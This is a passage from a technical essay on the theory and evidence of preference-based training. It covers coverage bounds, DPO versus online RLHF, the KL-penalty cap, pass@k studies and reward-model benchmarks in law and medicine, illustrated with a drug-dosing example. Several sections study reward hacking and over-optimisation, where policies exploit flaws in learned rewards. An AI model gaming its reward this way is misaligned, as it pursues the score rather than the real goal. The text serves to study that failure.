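In the numerator, y comes from the target policy and y′ from a fixed reference, usually the answers in the dataset. The formula needs a reference because comparisons provide information only about differences between scores. In the denominator, y₁ and y₂ are a pair from the dataset. The symbol sup_r means the largest value over all reward functions the model could represent.

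In the clarity-only example, suppose the target policy always gives the right dose and writes as clearly as the dataset's answers do. A reward function with the correct weight on clarity and a weight of 0 on the dose makes no error on any pair in the dataset, so the denominator is 0. It misses the true gap of 4 between a right dose and a wrong one, so the numerator is 4 and the coefficient is unbounded.

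The coefficient becomes finite if the dataset contains a few right answers. If a share q of the answers give the right dose, and clarity is unrelated to dose, the coefficient is √((1 − q)/(2q)). This is about 7 when one answer in 100 is right, and about 71 when one in 10,000 is. In the second case, only about 20 of 100,000 pairs would compare a right dose with a wrong one.

### Covering one good policy

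A dataset can't cover every answer a model might write. Zhan and colleagues show that it doesn't have to, as long as it covers one good policy and the learner is pessimistic about everything else. Their method first finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons. It then keeps every other reward function that fits almost as well, scores each policy by the least favourable of them, and picks the policy with the best score. With high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the target policy by at most

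constant · C · κ · √(log(size of the reward class / δ) / N)

Here N is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The size of the reward class measures how many different reward functions the model could represent. Since the bound grows with C and shrinks with √N, the number of comparisons needed grows with C². Going from one right answer in 100 to one in 10,000 therefore requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

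When one answer is far better than the other, nearly every rater picks it, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. The factor κ reflects this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 if rewards range over 1 point and about 150 if they range over 5.

Pessimism makes single-policy coverage sufficient because the learner does not have to know how bad the uncovered answers are. Suppose the dataset compares right and wrong doses of the drug but contains no answer that recommends a different drug. Some of the reward functions that fit the comparisons rate the other drug very highly and some very poorly. The learner uses the poor ratings, so it avoids the other drug and can still learn the right dose. If the dataset contains only wrong doses, the same pessimism leads the learner to recommend a clearly written wrong dose. The method is guaranteed only to match the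 best policy that the data cover, which may not be a good one.

Choosing a policy by its worst case is hard to compute in general, and standard RLHF instead trains on the single best-fitting reward function. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, training on that function can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds. The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the true reward. Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that every learning method has cases where the loss grows with the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of an answer and the dataset's. This ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a decision.

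### What DPO and online RLHF each need

Standard RLHF isn't pessimistic in this sense, but it has the KL penalty, and in theory DPO does too. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the penalty protects the two methods to different degrees. They call standard RLHF "online" because it samples answers from the policy during training, though raters don't compare these new answers.

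Song and colleagues assume that the answers in the dataset came from the starting model. Global coverage then means that for every possible policy π and every answer,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

This requires the starting model to give every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so a finite C_glo usually exists, but it is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. The least likely of them has a probability of at most about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰, so C_glo must be at least about 10⁴⁷⁰.

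Coverage within a KL ball applies the same limit only to policies whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most some number ε. The largest ratio among those policies, C_ε, is never more than C_glo and can be far smaller.

DPO needs global coverage because its penalty acts only on answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues show how this fails with three possible answers, of which the starting model writes only the first two. DPO can slightly underrate both, fit the data almost perfectly, and move the missing probability to the third answer, which appears in no comparison. In their example, underrating each covered answer by 0.05 leaves the two with a total probability of exp(−0.05/β). At β = 0.1 this is 61%, and the third answer gets the other 39%. The KL divergence from the starting model is then infinite, because that model never writes the third answer.

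Online RLHF measures the penalty on the policy's own answers, so it would notice this drift. If the learned reward always stays between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R′/β. Coverage within a ball of that size is then enough, and Song and colleagues obtain the bound

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ constant · C_ε · √ε_reward

J is the true reward minus the KL penalty. The left side is the regret, or how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. On the right, ε_reward is the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the starting model. Reducing that error a hundredfold makes the bound ten times smaller. The bound for DPO has the same form, with C_glo in place of C_ε.

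On a specialist question, the weaker condition can still require a large C_ε. Suppose the starting model writes answer A once in 1,000 tries and the reward model underrates it by 4 points. This adds only 0.016 to the mean squared error, so the reward model looks accurate. A policy that always wrote A would have a KL divergence of about 6.9, well within the limit of 20 that R′ = 5 and β = 0.5 allow. C_ε is therefore at least 1,000, and the bound on regret is at least 126 times the constant. A bound that large guarantees nothing when rewards span only 10 points.

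The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, where r* is the rater's own implicit reward. If most raters believe the usual dose is safe, r* reflects that belief, and a policy with zero regret recommends the usual dose.

Song and colleagues also tested a remedy called HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh answers from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 compared with 69. HyPO still did worse than full online RLHF, so the difference in coverage may not explain all of the online method's advantage.

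### Learning about answers nobody compared

When answers share features, comparisons can provide enough coverage without including every answer. In another experiment, Song and colleagues described 100 possible answers by 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, which did not include the best answer. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning still raised the best answer's probability, because the comparisons had revealed the value of every feature. Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that comparing one answer gave no information about another. DPO raised the average probability of the answers left out of the comparisons, whether they were good or bad.

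A reward model could therefore learn to give a high score to the right dose of this drug without being trained on any comparison that includes that dose. Comparisons about other drugs that the kidneys clear might teach it to reward adjusting the dose for poor kidney function. But this requires the reward model to represent the drugs as alike in being cleared by the kidneys, and the dataset to contain pairs in which the adjustment decides which answer is better.

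### Rare answers and chance labels

Sparse comparisons cause a different problem when labels can be wrong by chance. An answer that appears in only one comparison may get a misleading label, and there are no other comparisons to average out the error.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two kinds of reward hacking that result. In the first, a poor answer wins one of its few comparisons by luck, and training makes it much more likely. In the second, a good answer loses by luck, and training makes a good starting model worse. In the dosing case, a model that already writes A most of the time could stop doing so after training on a single unlucky comparison.

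They prove that DPO and several related methods can suffer from both. In their example of the first kind, there are three possible answers with true rewards between 0 and 1, and the best one has good coverage. However large the dataset, there is at least about a 10% chance that the trained policy earns over 0.15 less reward than the best available policy. In the example of the second kind, training starts from the best policy and lowers its reward by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability. Both can happen even when the trained policy stays close to the starting model.

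These results also answer a possible objection to the three-answer argument against DPO. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that earlier proofs of failure relied on unbounded rewards or on events whose probability approaches zero, and they place Song and colleagues' proof in the second group. Rashidinejad and Tian's own proof relies on neither. Their remedy makes training pessimistic about rarely compared answers and gradually reduces the influence of labels that look untrustworthy. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but that is a general chat test, so the gain is weak evidence about rare specialist answers.

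### Over-optimisation

As a policy moves further from the starting model, more of its answers are unlike those in the comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against those models. The gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell, while the score the policy was trained on kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline when policies trained with DPO move far from the starting model.

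Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the number of comparisons affects this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons are available and the policy's KL divergence is at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

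σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit the prompt. The quantity 2pM is roughly the number of compared answers that suit it. The limit holds even if every label is correct, and for every way of fitting a reward model.

If 200 compared answers suit the prompt, the gain can't exceed 3.3σ. With 20,000, the limit is 4.5σ, so a hundredfold increase in data raises it by little more than a third. With only two, the limit is 1.5σ, and with none it is zero. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with log(pM). A larger K risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one wastes information in the comparisons. This is awkward for specialist work because developers usually set a single β for all prompts. A setting that suits essay requests, which have thousands of relevant comparisons, may be too loose for questions about kidney function.

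They tested the rule by treating the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct and training smaller models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of those choices. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gain reached with the smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did almost as well as its square root, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Growth followed much the same pattern when they randomly changed a third of the labels. The theory treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, so it leaves out learning from shared features. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human raters.

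### Collecting comparisons during training

Developers can reduce these problems by asking raters to compare the policy's latest answers, retraining the reward model, and repeating. If the policy drifts towards odd answers that score well, the next round of comparisons includes them and raters can reject them.

New rounds can also make a rare good answer common. If A makes up one answer in 100 in the first round, the concentrability coefficient is about 7. If raters prefer A and training raises its share to one in ten, the coefficient for answers from the new policy falls to about 2. At one in two, it is 0.7, so each round makes the next more informative about the dose.

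This works only if raters can recognise A. If most of them prefer B, A becomes rarer in each later round. Collecting comparisons during training changes which answers raters see but does not teach them anything about the drug. It also does not cover answers that the policy never writes.

### Scores on specialist tests

Researchers test reward models by giving them pairs of answers and checking how often they score the better one higher. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs on Chinese law, with tasks ranging from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal expertise wrote the rubrics, a program or a language model scored answers from about 30 models, and people then checked each pair.

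Claude Opus 4.7, a general model prompted to act as a judge, scored highest, at 86.9%. The top 14 were all general models prompted as judges. Fine-tuned reward models, which can lead general benchmarks, scored between 62.6% and 78.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

Size accounts for much of this difference, because the fine-tuned reward models are small and the leading judges are mostly large. It is fairer to compare a reward model with the language model it was built from. Qwen3-8B scores 75.7% when prompted as a judge, and a Skywork reward model built on it scores 78.1%. Llama 3.1 8B scores 67.4% as a prompted judge, and two Skywork reward models built on it score 67.0% and 70.9%. Training on general comparisons therefore changed legal accuracy by between −0.4 and +3.5 percentage points, a weak but mostly positive effect.

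Legal comparisons gave mixed results too. Huang and colleagues trained reward models on about 39,000 legal pairs, which GPT-5.2 had labelled using reference answers. A conventional reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored 73.0%, below the untrained model's 75.7%, while one that wrote out its judgement scored 79.0%. With Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds beat the untrained model's 65.8%, scoring 72.6% and 70.8%. Showing the untrained Qwen3-8B a reference answer raised its score to 82.3%. The model could often recognise the better answer once it had the relevant law, so missing knowledge probably explains many of its mistakes.

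Small differences near the top of the ranking may not mean much, because human annotators agreed only 79% to 84% of the time in a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs. The ranking still predicts whether a reward model is useful for choosing answers. When ten of the models each chose one of four answers by Qwen3-4B to questions from two other legal tests, they ranked in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench. The best model raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, and the weakest lowered it slightly.

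Medical benchmarks show that a single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Geng and colleagues built ProMedical-Bench from 795 medical cases, and licensed physicians checked the answers against rubrics. The benchmark has 3,625 answer pairs on basic accuracy and completeness, 1,650 on extra qualities such as empathy, and 230 on safety.

| Model acting as judge | Accuracy and completeness | Extra qualities | Safety |
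|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 91.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 89.1% | 80.0% |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a general reward model | 79.4% | 81.7% | 60.4% |
| medical_o1_verifier_3B, a medical reward model | 77.2% | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| ProMedical-RM-8B (Qwen3) | 90.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% |

The general reward model is right about four times in five on the first two kinds of pair but is not far above chance on safety pairs. There are only 230 safety pairs, so its score on them has a margin of error of about six points. Its accuracy across all 5,505 pairs would be about 79%, so someone who saw only that figure would not notice the weakness on safety.

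ProMedical-RM-8B shows that a small reward model can do much better on safety when its training data label safety separately. Geng and colleagues work for the company that built this model, and they made its training data by the same process as the test, so its lead may be smaller on other tests. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) applies this kind of testing to medical images, using 1,026 cases labelled by experts.

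### Transfer from general comparisons to specialist fields

Some preferences learned from clean data carry over to noisier data. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained on clean data picked the preferred answer in 71% of noisier legal pairs and 63% of science pairs, compared with 55% and 56% for the base model. The pairs came from SHP, which ranks Reddit answers by users' votes. The legal figure therefore measures agreement with Reddit voters, who may reward the same qualities in legal answers as in any others.

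Transfer is more useful when the shared feature is one that experts also care about. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested whether models prefer answers that stick to the documents provided and decline to answer when the evidence is missing. Their benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench, but it covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and language models labelled its pairs. Training on general comparisons about using evidence, with no legal preferences included, improved the legal scores of both models tested. Models trained mainly on the Victorian data also improved on American legal tests, by 16.2 points on one about housing statutes. A Victorian criminal law manual doesn't contain American housing rules, so the models probably carried over the habit of checking an answer against its source.

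Training in one specialist field can also help in another. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), researchers found ways to exploit rewards based on medical rubrics, repaired the rewards, and used them to train a 27-billion-parameter model. On a hard test of professional work, the model's score rose by 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. Its overall score rose by 6.6 points, but only to 25.5 out of 100. Training with the unrepaired rewards raised the overall score by only 1.2 points.

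Reward models can generalise less well between two qualities of the same answer than between two fields. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers models trained on scientists' judgements of research. Models trained only on novelty scored between 0.41 and 0.49 when tested on feasibility, while a model trained on feasibility scored 0.58 in biology. Judgements of novelty were little help in predicting feasibility, much as in the example of clarity and dose. Training on a single field beat training on all fields together in social science, where data were fairly plentiful, but not consistently in medicine and chemistry, which had far fewer examples.

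## What training can draw out of the starting model

Even with perfect raters and a perfect reward model, a correct answer can be rewarded only if the policy writes it. Suppose a fully correct answer earns 1, a useless one 0, and a partly correct one something in between. How much the policy can learn then depends on how often the starting model writes the right answer.

### The most that training can raise an answer

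The exact solution of the training objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x), the average of that factor over the starting model's answers. No reward is below 0, so the average is at least 1. No reward is above 1, so the factor is at most exp(1/β). Therefore

π*(y|x) ≤ π_ref(y|x) · exp(1/β)

At β = 0.1, training can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(10), or about 22,000. If the starting model writes an answer once in a million tries, training can raise its probability to at most about 2.2%, even if the answer is perfect and the reward model gives it the highest score.

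The KL penalty causes this cap. If the starting model writes the right answer one time in a million, a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, from the starting model. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 1.38, which is more than the whole reward for being right. The table shows the best policy's probability of writing the right answer when every other answer gets a reward of 0.

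| Starting probability | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.9% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

The same cap applies to the total probability of all correct answers to a prompt, so if the model could word the right dose in a thousand ways, the probabilities of those wordings are added together. Few short answers are as rare as one in a million, but long ones can be. If a treatment plan needs 20 independent decisions and the model gets each one right half the time, it will get the whole plan right about once in a million tries.

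Developers can loosen the cap by lowering β or by training in rounds, with each round's trained policy as the next round's starting model. A second round at β = 0.1 would raise the answer's probability from 2.2% to 99.8%, the same result as a single round at β = 0.05. A looser cap brings more over-optimisation with a real reward model, though there would be no reason to keep the cap tight if the reward were perfect.

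### Finding the answer first

The exact solution describes the best policy but doesn't show how to reach it. In practice, the policy has to sample an answer before training can reinforce it. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples have about a 0.1% chance of including it. It takes about 693,000 samples to have a 50% chance of seeing it at least once.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, shows what happens in the meantime. It samples a group of G answers to each prompt and gives answer i the weight

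A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If one answer in a group of eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the right one gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight earn 0, every weight is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

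Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers. If each answer is right with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

A group of eight answers provides a training signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If each answer has probability p of being right, 99% of groups do when p is one half and 8% do when p is 1%. When p is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 does. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (October 2026) still lists the lack of a signal from all-wrong groups among the fundamental limitations of this kind of training.

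These figures treat each prompt separately, but a policy can also improve on one question by training on others, since the same weights produce all its answers. For example, training on questions about other drugs that the kidneys clear might make answer A likely before the policy has ever written it for this drug.

### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

A correct reward is useful even without training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so N caps the increase much as exp(1/β) does.

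Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that determines whether best-of-N succeeds. They call it the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

Here π̂ is the pretrained model and π is a policy worth matching, such as a pharmacist who always answers correctly. The probability is over prompts x and answers y drawn from π. The coverage profile is the share of π's answers that π̂ produces at most 1/N as often as π does. A smaller value is better.

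Suppose the pharmacist has one fixed answer to each of 100 questions. For 90 of them, the model writes that answer at least once in 50 tries on average, and for the other ten, once in a million. Cov_100 is then 10%. With 300 samples per question, best-of-N finds nearly all of the 90 answers and almost none of the ten, so it falls short of the pharmacist by about 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, best-of-N with a number of samples proportional to N falls short of the good policy by Cov_N, up to constant factors.

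### Why good prediction is not enough

Developers usually track pretraining by its prediction loss, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the text that came next. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data. The excess over that minimum is the average of log(π_D/π̂), where π_D is the distribution that the data came from and π̂ is the model's distribution. The coverage profile depends on how often π_D/π̂ is very large, which the average may not reveal.

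Of two hypothetical models, Model 1 matches the data exactly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1%, all specialist questions, it gives the data's answers one millionth of the probability they should have. Its excess loss is 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14 nats. Model 2 gives every answer in the data half the probability it should have, so its excess loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Model 1 predicts the data much better on average, but best-of-N with any practical N fails on its specialist questions. With Model 2, a few extra samples make up for the error on every prompt.

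A low loss gives only a weak guarantee about Cov_N. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most the excess loss on whole answers divided by (log N − 1). If that excess is 2, the bound guarantees a Cov_N below 10% only with over a billion samples. Excess loss also tends to add up across tokens, so the guarantee weakens as answers get longer.

Next-token prediction works better than this bound suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile improves faster than the loss as data increases, and without the same dependence on length. They also trained small models to find paths through graphs. In one run, the model's predictions kept improving while its coverage got worse, and for large N the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than the loss did.

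All of this measures the model against its training data. Chen and colleagues assume that the data already contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability, and write that there is otherwise "little hope" of good coverage. Whether this reasoning applies to specialist work depends largely on that assumption. Published labels state how to adjust many drugs for poor kidney function, so a model trained on them may cover the dosing question well. But a pharmacist's reasons for departing from the label in an unusual case may never have been written down. Written knowledge can also be too rare to appear in the training data. If a fact appears in one document in a million, a random sample of 100,000 documents has only about a 10% chance of including it.

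For best-of-N, then, coverage settles the matter. Chen and colleagues say it is not clear what minimal conditions reinforcement learning needs.

### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable on those it already could. They have mostly studied verifiable rewards, which need no learned reward model (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). In mathematics and programming, these rewards come close to being correct everywhere.

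The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For large k, it can fall while pass@1, the accuracy on a single try, rises. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and after training it solves them 90% and 0% of the time. Its pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

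In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards and found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at k = 128.

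They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

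The early losses are small. Six training algorithms left pass@256 on the new problems between 67.0% and 69.7%, which is closer to no gain than to a decline. The loss is clearer after longer training.

In problem-by-problem comparisons, too, the trained model solved almost no problems that the starting model had not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a Qwen2.5-7B starting model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

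A model with hundreds of tries can guess a number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model had solved, at least one correct answer was backed by correct reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

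The cap of exp(1/β) can't explain these results. Yue and colleagues ran their main comparison of algorithms without a KL penalty, which removes the cap. When they added a penalty with β = 0.001, the cap was exp(1,000), too high to matter. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

The exact solution also can't lower pass@k. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, Z(x) is never more than exp(1/β), so no right answer ends up less likely than it started. The fall must come from how training works in practice. A rare right answer that the policy doesn't sample gets no credit, and updates that favour the sampled answers can make it less likely. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of eight helped a little, but the starting model still had the higher pass@k at large k.

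Yue and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the policy finds so little new. Reinforcement learning discovered new strategies in Go, but there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves. The starting model makes learning possible by confining the search to sensible text, but this also keeps the policy close to methods the starting model already uses. A model that had instead learned from a stronger model's worked solutions beat its starting model at every k.

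### Partial credit on problems the model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small new programming language, so no model had seen programs in it during pretraining. In one family of problems, a program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 tries each. After training on 742 other problems, its pass@k reached 100%.

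Ordinary training with a reward for passing every test failed, as expected from the argument about all-wrong groups. The team then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The model began to learn, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Training succeeded when the team used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, under 1% of programs passed every test, and then the rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

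Training succeeded because partial credit ranked wrong programs by how close they came to being correct. This moved the policy to a point where full solutions were rare but could be found by sampling. Even with partial credit, the policy wrote about 350,000 programs, at 768 per step, before the jump. The runs used no KL penalty, so nothing capped the rise.

A model that fails all 128 tries at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. All 12,800 failures together are compatible with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,300. Sun and colleagues show that training can take a model from no observed success to near-perfect success, which is what matters in practice, but they can't rule out that the starting model would eventually have written a correct program.

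Practice on other problems could replace partial credit, but only if they were closely related to the target family. The team first trained the model on three basic families of problems. It then trained one copy on problems about matching patterns in the tape, which went on to master the target family. Another copy practised reading the tape as a binary number, and its pass rate stayed low, although the two kinds of practice problem were about equally hard.

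Even with the warm-up, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder family of tasks. Its partial credit rose slightly and then levelled off. In separate tasks on simulating bouncing balls, a trained model succeeded 60–70% of the time on new combinations of skills it had learned separately, but almost never on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### A few worked solutions

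In a curriculum study from June 2026, Cai and colleagues gave models a different kind of help. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, on mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they first had the current model try every training problem 256 times. They then picked problems it solved only after many tries or not at all, had a teacher model write worked solutions to a few of them, and trained the model on those solutions. Next, they used reinforcement learning on problems chosen to be hard but not all out of reach.

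The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three test sets by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, 538 test problems went unsolved in 256 tries before training. After training with the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but 350 problems were unsolved in total, so the models must also have failed on 38 that they could solve before.

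The teacher wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round, or 60 to 103 in total for each model. That is very little text for a gain of this size, and the gain came on separate tests, so the models must have learned more than the answers to particular problems. But Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the worked solutions alone, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effects of problem selection and reinforcement learning.

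The gain may also be smaller than it appears. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason at length, yet it scored 0% on a single try at AIME 2024 and 16.7% in 256 tries, well below the 40.0% of the older Qwen2.5-7B. The test set-up, perhaps a length limit or a required format, may have hidden what the models could do. If so, some of the improvement would come from learning to fit the set-up. For Qwen3-8B, plain reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did.

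The plain training was also a weak baseline. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-try score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 17.7% to 24.0%. Yue and colleagues raised the same model's score from 34.5% to 74.4% with different training problems and prompts. In their tests, the model solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 tries before any training, slightly more than the 95.9% it reached in Cai and colleagues' tests after the full curriculum.

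### Agents that can look things up

An agent with a search tool can find information that its weights lack. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning helps more in that setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, rewarding it for matching the known answer. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which contained the information it needed. In "bridge" questions, the agent has to find one fact before it knows what to search for next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it first has to find out who the director is.

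With 64 tries per question and up to five rounds of searching per try, the starting model solved 77 of 100 bridge questions and the reinforcement-trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had missed and missed one that the starting model had solved. A copy of the starting model trained to imitate 200 expert search records, made from the same questions, solved 73. On a single try, the reinforcement-trained model did slightly worse than the starting model (33.5% against 36.3%), and it did better only from about four tries onward. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

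The model gained five questions and lost one, and this net gain of four is weak evidence that training helped. If training had no effect and each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics questions without the tool, which the training did not include, the model gained three and lost three.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, meaning that training made the agent's more successful existing strategies more common. Training mostly changed how the agent reasoned about the paragraphs it found, rather than what it searched for. The extra information came from the search tool, which the starting model also had, so training can only have taught the agent to use the tool better.

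The same improvement can look like reweighting or a new ability, depending on how many tries pass@k allows. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries goes from 6% to 96%. A researcher who stops at 64 tries will usually record a new ability, while one who allows 10,000 will see that training made an existing ability more reliable. Language models give almost every text some probability, so with unlimited tries nearly nothing would count as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

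The results of the four experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Plain training with an all-or-nothing reward mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find. The larger gains at high k occurred when training included partial credit, closely related practice problems or a teacher's solutions.

### From checked answers to RLHF

RLHF uses the same training loop as most of these experiments. The policy samples answers, something scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high-scoring answers. If training with a check that is always right fails because the policy never samples a correct answer, replacing the check with a reward model won't make the policy sample one.

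The argument is weaker for answers that can be partly right. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 gives no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, but a reward model gives each wrong answer its own score. In the dosing case, an answer that cuts the dose too little should score above B, which doesn't cut it at all. RLHF may therefore provide the kind of partial credit that Sun and colleagues had to add. This helps only if the scores rise as answers get closer to the right one. When a real reward model ranks wrong answers by their tone, training pushes the policy towards the tone it scores highly instead of towards the right answer.

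The KL penalty makes RLHF more restrictive than the training in these experiments. Sun and colleagues dropped the penalty, as did Yue and colleagues in their comparison of algorithms, which is fairly safe with a reliable checker. Developers who rely on a learned reward have more reason to keep it, so the cap of exp(1/β) may limit RLHF even though it didn't apply in these experiments.

Pass@256 also matters less in specialist work than in these studies, because someone has to pick out the good answer, and a clinician won't read 256 treatment plans. When no automatic check exists, raising single-try accuracy from 10% to 28% is very useful, even if the model could already have found those answers with enough tries.

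The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by late 2026, and larger models may cover more of what experts know. The choice of tasks weakens the inference more. Sun and colleagues put the full rules of their programming language into every prompt, so the model had all the facts it needed and had to discover a method. In the dosing case, the model may lack a fact about one drug. If it guesses among ten plausible doses, a correct reward will soon teach it the right one, but it will learn little about the next drug unless the two are related in a way it already represents.

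## Whether expert demonstrations can supply missing knowledge

Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the policy never writes, but an expert can write the answer and the model can learn to imitate it. This is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and an expert's answer y, training minimises

−Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the answer's t-th token, a word or part of one, and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. Suppose a pharmacist writes "halve" where the model gives that word a probability of one in 1,000. The word alone adds 6.9 to the loss, so training pushes its probability up, whether or not the model would ever have sampled it.

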